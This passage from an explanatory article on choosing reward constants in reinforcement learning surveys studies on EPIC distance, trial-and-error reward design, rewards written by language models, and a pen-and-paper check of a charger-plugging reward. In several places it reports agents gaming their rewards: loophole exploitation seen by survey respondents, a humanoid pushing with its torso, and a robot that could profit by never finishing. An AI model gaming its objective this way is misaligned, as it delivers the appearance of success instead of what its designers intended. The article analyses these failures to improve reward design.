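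Researchers now often use EPIC to compare learned reward functions with known ones. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) reports distances of 0.47 to 0.54 from Meta-World's hand-written rewards, compared with 0.56 to 0.71 for three other methods. This is an improvement, but a distance of 0.5 means a correlation of only 0.5. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a fall in EPIC distance as evidence that fine-tuning improved the reward model, not just the policies trained on it.

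*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives a reason for caution in using distance from a reference reward to predict benchmark scores. It examines four automated systems that write and revise reward functions, including RDA, with ten runs of each system per task. On Meta-World's set of ten tasks, the functions were about 0.2 to 0.3 from the reference reward, compared with 0.65 for random functions. But the rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on those tasks and +0.08 on four MuJoCo tasks.

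This is consistent with the maze experiment, where the good and bad learned functions were much further apart. EPIC may be able to separate a sensible reward function from a hopeless one but not rank several sensible ones. The study also measured distances over a competent policy's transitions, the kind of narrow sample in which the fault in Mirage didn't show up.

### What a distance of zero leaves open

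Training on two reward functions at distance zero can still produce very different agents, because the distance ignores rescaling and shaping. Rescaling matters when there is an entropy bonus, and shaping can change how fast an agent learns.

Correlation also ignores added constants, which can make it misleading for tasks that end. Raising a delivery robot's step penalty from 1 to 17 lowers the reward by the same amount at every step. If a researcher leaves out the zero rewards after the end of an episode, the EPIC distance between the two reward functions is zero, even though the larger penalty makes crashing immediately the robot's best policy.

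A distance also can't show that either function is what the designer wants. The delivery robot's constants and the same constants multiplied by five are at distance zero, and with either set the robot would accept a crash on one delivery in twenty. Gleave and colleagues suggest that, without a true reward to compare with, researchers could group learned functions by distance and trust larger groups more. This fails if the functions share a mistake, as they might if they were learned from the same data.

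Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that these distances are hard to use during design because they require a true reward function, and a designer who had one would seldom need another. They instead compare how a reward function ranks possible behaviours with how a person ranks them.

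## How do designers choose the constants, and how can the choice be checked?

Most designers choose the constants by trial and error. They set the constants, train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the constants and train again. When Knox and colleagues asked the teams behind the driving papers how they had designed their rewards, all eight that described their process had worked this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 people who had recently designed a reward function, and 22 had used trial and error. To judge a candidate reward function, 18 of the 24 watched the agent trained on it, and only 2 used the function to score example episodes.

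Trial and error catches some mistakes. Seven of the 24 had seen their agent exploit a loophole and changed the reward function to close it. But each trial tests the reward function with only one algorithm, one set of settings and one length of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically train the final agent for longer than any agent in the trials, which gives it more time to find loopholes the trials missed.

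### Testing 5,196 reward functions

Booth and colleagues measured how well a reward function's performance carries over to other settings. They used Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The aim is to avoid hunger for as many of an episode's 200 steps as possible. Eating relieves hunger for one step, but the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again.

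A reward function for this task has four constants, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The true reward is 1 on each step without hunger and 0 on the others. The researchers tried nine values between −1 and 1 for each constant and excluded functions that obviously favoured staying at the water, leaving 5,196 functions. They trained 10 agents on each function in each setting with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated action values. They ranked the functions by the true reward that the agents collected over all of training.

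They also compared four algorithms on 107 functions written by people. The table shows how well the rankings agreed, measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| What changed | Functions ranked | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
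| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO or Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO or DDQN (a variant of DQN) | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C or DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN or Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C or Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

A τ of 0.07 means that, ties aside, the two rankings put a pair of functions in the same order about 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

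The discount-factor results mix two effects, because changing γ can change which policy is optimal as well as how easily the agent learns it. The learning rate cannot change the optimal policy, so it gives cleaner evidence. Chance differences between training runs also push τ towards zero, but when Booth and colleagues retested some of the most extreme cases 1,000 times, one function still led to nearly three times as much true reward with a learning rate of 0.05 as with 0.25.

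The comparison between algorithms had fewer retests. One reward function had averaged 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C over 10 runs. Over 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still large, but picking the most extreme case had exaggerated it. PPO and A2C agreed most closely, and for both the true reward was the best of the 107 functions.

### Thirty practitioners and a wrong task

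The 107 functions came from a second study, in which Booth and colleagues gave 30 people an hour to train the best Hungry Thirsty agent they could. Participants chose the reward function, the algorithm and its settings. All had research experience with reinforcement learning or had taken a course that covered it in depth, although 7 were undergraduates and most of the others were graduate students.

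Sixteen of the 30 (53%) submitted a reward function that specified the wrong task. To keep chance differences in learning from affecting the test, the researchers calculated a near-optimal policy for each submission and checked whether it did as well as one calculated from the true reward. When the food and water were close together, 83% of submissions passed, but only 47% also passed when they were in opposite corners.

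One participant set the reward to −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and 1 for being neither. The optimal policy for these rewards is to stay hungry beside the water, even though their order looks sensible. A hungry agent that stays at the water gets 0.5 on most steps, while one that leaves for food nine steps away has only a 39% chance of getting there before it becomes thirsty. The participant submitted these rewards despite having remarked during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea.

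Booth and colleagues trace many of these errors to a habit of rating each state by how good it seems, which 83% of participants described in some form. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Although every available algorithm could learn from the true reward alone, 97% added shaping rewards.

The study also found that 15 of 22 participants (68%) had *overfitted* their reward function, that is, fitted it to their own training set-up at the expense of others. The 22 were those who had tried several functions and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts. The researchers counted a participant as overfitting if any function they had tried and rejected did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition is generous because someone who tried more functions had more chances to meet it.

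The clearest example is about scale. One participant tried rewards of −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1, which led to a total of 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted −5, 15, 5 and 100, which led to 1,031. Divided by 100, the submitted rewards are −0.05, 0.15, 0.05 and 1, close to the rejected ones. The overall size of the rewards is therefore the most likely reason for the much lower total.

Most engineers have more than an hour to work on an unfamiliar problem. But the task had only four constants and a true measure that everyone knew, while real projects often have more constants and no such measure.

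### Keeping the learning aid separate

Knox and colleagues accept two kinds of tuning. A designer may tune a shaping reward freely if the true reward stays separate and fixed, because the shaping reward is then part of the method for solving the problem, like the learning rate. A designer may also revise the true reward after watching an agent and realising that they want something different. If the delivery robot parks in front of a fire exit, its designer has learned that blocked exits matter and should add them to the reward. Raising the arrival reward because the robot then learns faster fits neither case, since it changes the accepted crash risk for a reason unrelated to crashes.

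Booth and colleagues therefore recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to help the algorithm learn. Researchers can then tune the second version for each algorithm and use the first to compare all the agents. But 8 of the 10 driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping rewards without identifying which part of the reward was the true one.

Designers can also test constants before training an agent. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. An expert had chosen the better landing in each of 148 pairs of video clips, and the researchers showed the participants a random 15 of these pairs. All participants could see the return that their current weights gave to each clip.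 Six also saw a score for how well those returns matched the expert's choices. Without ties, this score is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 12 matches out of 15 give 0.6.

Agents trained on the final weights landed on the target in 63% of attempts when the weights came from the group with the score, compared with 20% for the group without it. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The work also remained slow, at 44 adjustments per person with the score and 50 without it. The method cannot reveal a loophole that does not appear in any of the clips.

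Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) use a similar score in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* to discard unpromising reward functions for a racing game before training. Discarding them early matters because training one full-strength driver takes about ten days on a dozen game consoles and a data-centre chip.

### Rewards written by language models

In the Gran Turismo project, a language model writes the reward functions. Many such systems build on Eureka, a 2023 method in which the model writes several reward functions, the system trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best one based on the results. This replaces the designer's manual trial and error with computation, but a person or a model still has to choose constants that work together.

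In *Text2Touch*, Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot hand to turn an object with its fingertips and found that Eureka's fixed success bonus was a weak point. Eureka adds this bonus to whatever reward the language model has written, but the scale of that reward varies widely. Over a 600-step episode, a reward of 0.01 per step adds up to 6, and 10 per step adds up to 6,000. A bonus of 100 would dominate the first total and hardly matter beside the second.

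Field and colleagues let the model scale both the success bonus and a penalty for failing early. They also tried a clearer prompt that listed all of the more than 70 variables a reward function could use. The table shows the most rotations per episode that each model's best reward function achieved.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
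| Original | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Clearer list only | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Scalable bonus and penalty only | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 5.42 | 5.26 |
| Both changes | 5.46 | 5.38 | 5.48 | 5.41 | 5.08 |

No model succeeded without the scalable bonus and penalty, and only two of the five succeeded with that change alone. With both changes, all five beat the 4.92 rotations achieved with a human-designed reward function. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of scaling, because the original formula had no penalty to scale. These models are also old, and newer ones may need less help with the prompt.

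Turcato, Iovino and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*, calculate the success bonus with a formula instead. If an episode lasts at most T steps, the bonus is

10 × T × max(sum of the positive rewards on the final step, 1)

As long as no earlier positive reward in the episode was larger, success then earns at least ten times as much as everything before it.

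To show why constants need this care, they trained an agent to move a point towards a target, rewarding it with b − d on each step, where d is the remaining distance. The agent learned well with b = 1 and much worse with b = 10. They explain that a large constant makes all positions look almost equally good. However, if an episode ended at the target, the larger constant would also have rewarded the agent for staying away. Repeating the test with fixed-length episodes would separate these explanations.

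RDA, described in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), prompts the model to bring every component of the reward into the range from 0 to 1, multiply each by an explicit weight and add the results. This makes the weights easier to read, but they don't show how much each component affects the reward. A component with a weight of 2 that varies only between 0.9 and 1 can change the reward by 0.2, while one with a weight of 0.5 that uses the whole range can change it by 0.5.

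In *SUN* (2026), another system for training robots, a language model adjusts only the weights, and the system divides the reward by their sum. Doubling all the weights therefore has no effect, and raising one weight lowers the share of all the others.

A larger weight can have the opposite of its intended effect. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to write formal descriptions of work processes. When syntax made up 60% of the reward, the syntax score was 0.662, compared with 0.926 under another version of the reward. The effect also depended on the model, since one responded partly as intended and another did not.

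The method of normalising can matter as much as the weights. In *Beyond Inference-Time Search*, Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write programs that choose the best combination of items under strict rules. Their hand-set reward gave 10% of the weight to format, 20% to working code and 70% to the normalised quality of the solution. With their original normalisation, 97.8% of solutions obeyed all the rules. When they changed one estimate used in normalising, the average fell to 70.4%.

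The standard deviation across the three training runs also rose from 0.15 to 24 percentage points, so the new estimate must have harmed some runs much more than others. Training used GRPO, which cancels the scale of the total reward within each group of answers but keeps the relative scale of its parts. A changed estimate can therefore still alter how much quality counts relative to format and working code.

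### Checking a reward function for plugging in a charger

Knox and colleagues list eight simple checks for reward functions, which include comparing the order of outcomes, calculating the tolerated risk and looking for loopholes. Varying each constant tenfold is a useful addition. All of these can be done with pen and paper. A reward function that RDA's model wrote as a first attempt shows what they reveal. A robot arm has up to 200 steps to pick up a charger and plug it into a socket, and on each step it earns the sum of these components:

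| Component | Maximum per step |
|---|---|
| Gripper near the charger, at the right height and angle | 1.8 |
| Charger in the gripper's grasp | 1.5 |
| Grasped charger close to its final position | 2 |
| Grasped charger at the right angle | 1 |
| Charger held closely | 0.5 |
| Charger plugged in | 8 |

A designer can check the constants by ranking the possible outcomes and seeing whether the rewards follow the same order. An open gripper beside the charger earns up to 1.8 per step, and one holding the charger far from the socket earns about 3.8. A gripper holding the charger at the right angle but 2 cm short of its final position earns 6.14, and one that has plugged the charger in and still holds it earns 14.8. These rewards are in the right order, but the function gives the same reward for a gentle insertion as for one that cracks the socket, so a designer who cares about the socket has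 to add a term for damage.

Designers can check the constants by computing how much risk they lead the robot to accept. Suppose the robot is holding the charger 2 cm short and can either stay there or try to plug it in. In the worst case, a failed attempt knocks the charger out of reach and the robot earns nothing more. If the episode continues after a success, trying has the higher expected return when the chance of success is above 6.14/14.8, or 0.41, so the robot should try even when failure is somewhat more likely than success. That risk may be acceptable in a simulator, but not if each failure breaks a charger.

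**Designers can check for repeatable bonuses.** The rewards for intermediate stages of the task are all repeatable, because the robot earns them again at every time step. Whether this causes trouble depends on whether the episode ends at success, which is set outside the reward function. If the episode continues after success, plugging in the charger early is best. If it ends at success, the robot earns 14.8 once for plugging the charger in, but about 921 for holding it 2 cm short for the remaining 150 time steps.

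RDA's prompt specified a large, one-time reward for success, but the code gives a reward of 8 on every step while the charger is in place. This difference makes the function work in episodes that continue after success. Readers often cannot check such details in published work. Of the 10 driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

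**Vary each constant tenfold.** For episodes that continue after success, changing one weight at a time gives these results:

| Change | Held 2 cm short | Plugged in | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 14.8 | 0.41 |
| Success weight 0.8 | 6.14 | 7.6 | 0.81 |
| Success weight 80 | 6.14 | 86.8 | 0.07 |
| Grasp weight 15 | 19.64 | 28.3 | 0.69 |
| Final-position weight 20 | 18.21 | 32.8 | 0.56 |

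Plugging the charger in always earns more than holding it short, because it does at least as well on every component. But the weights determine how much risk the robot accepts. The exact success weight needs little thought if the designer would accept any indifference point between 0.07 and 0.81; otherwise, it is the first number to justify.

For episodes that end at success, even a success weight of 80 is far too small. Turcato and colleagues' formula would set the bonus at 10 × 200 × 6.8 = 13,600, which is large enough. But with 150 steps left, that bonus would also lower the indifference point to about 0.07, so the robot would accept very risky attempts.

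The function has six more constants that control how quickly the rewards fade with distance or angle. One of them, set to 5 cm, is the scale for the charger's distance from its final position. If it were 0.5 cm, a charger 2 cm short would earn only 0.04 of the 2 points available for position, so the robot would get almost no guidance until it was within a few millimetres. The smaller scale would hardly change the optimal behaviour, but it could make the task much harder to learn.

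Designers should report the true measure of the task, here the success rate, separately from the return. Suppose two robots earn 2 per step on average until they reach the socket. The first gets there after 50 steps and holds the charger 2 cm short until the end, for a return of about 1,021. The second gets there after 160 steps, then plugs the charger in and keeps it there, for a return of 912. The first robot has the higher return even though it never plugged the charger in.

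Even the success rate may be only part of the true measure. Lee and colleagues also used a language model to score, from videos, how closely each agent followed its instructions. In one task, a humanoid robot had to push a package to a target with both hands. RDA's agent soon succeeded every time, but it leaned on the package with its torso and scored only 0.30 for following instructions. Revising the reward further raised this score to 0.68. RDA chooses its reward functions by a similar judgement of videos, so a person should watch some of the videos too.
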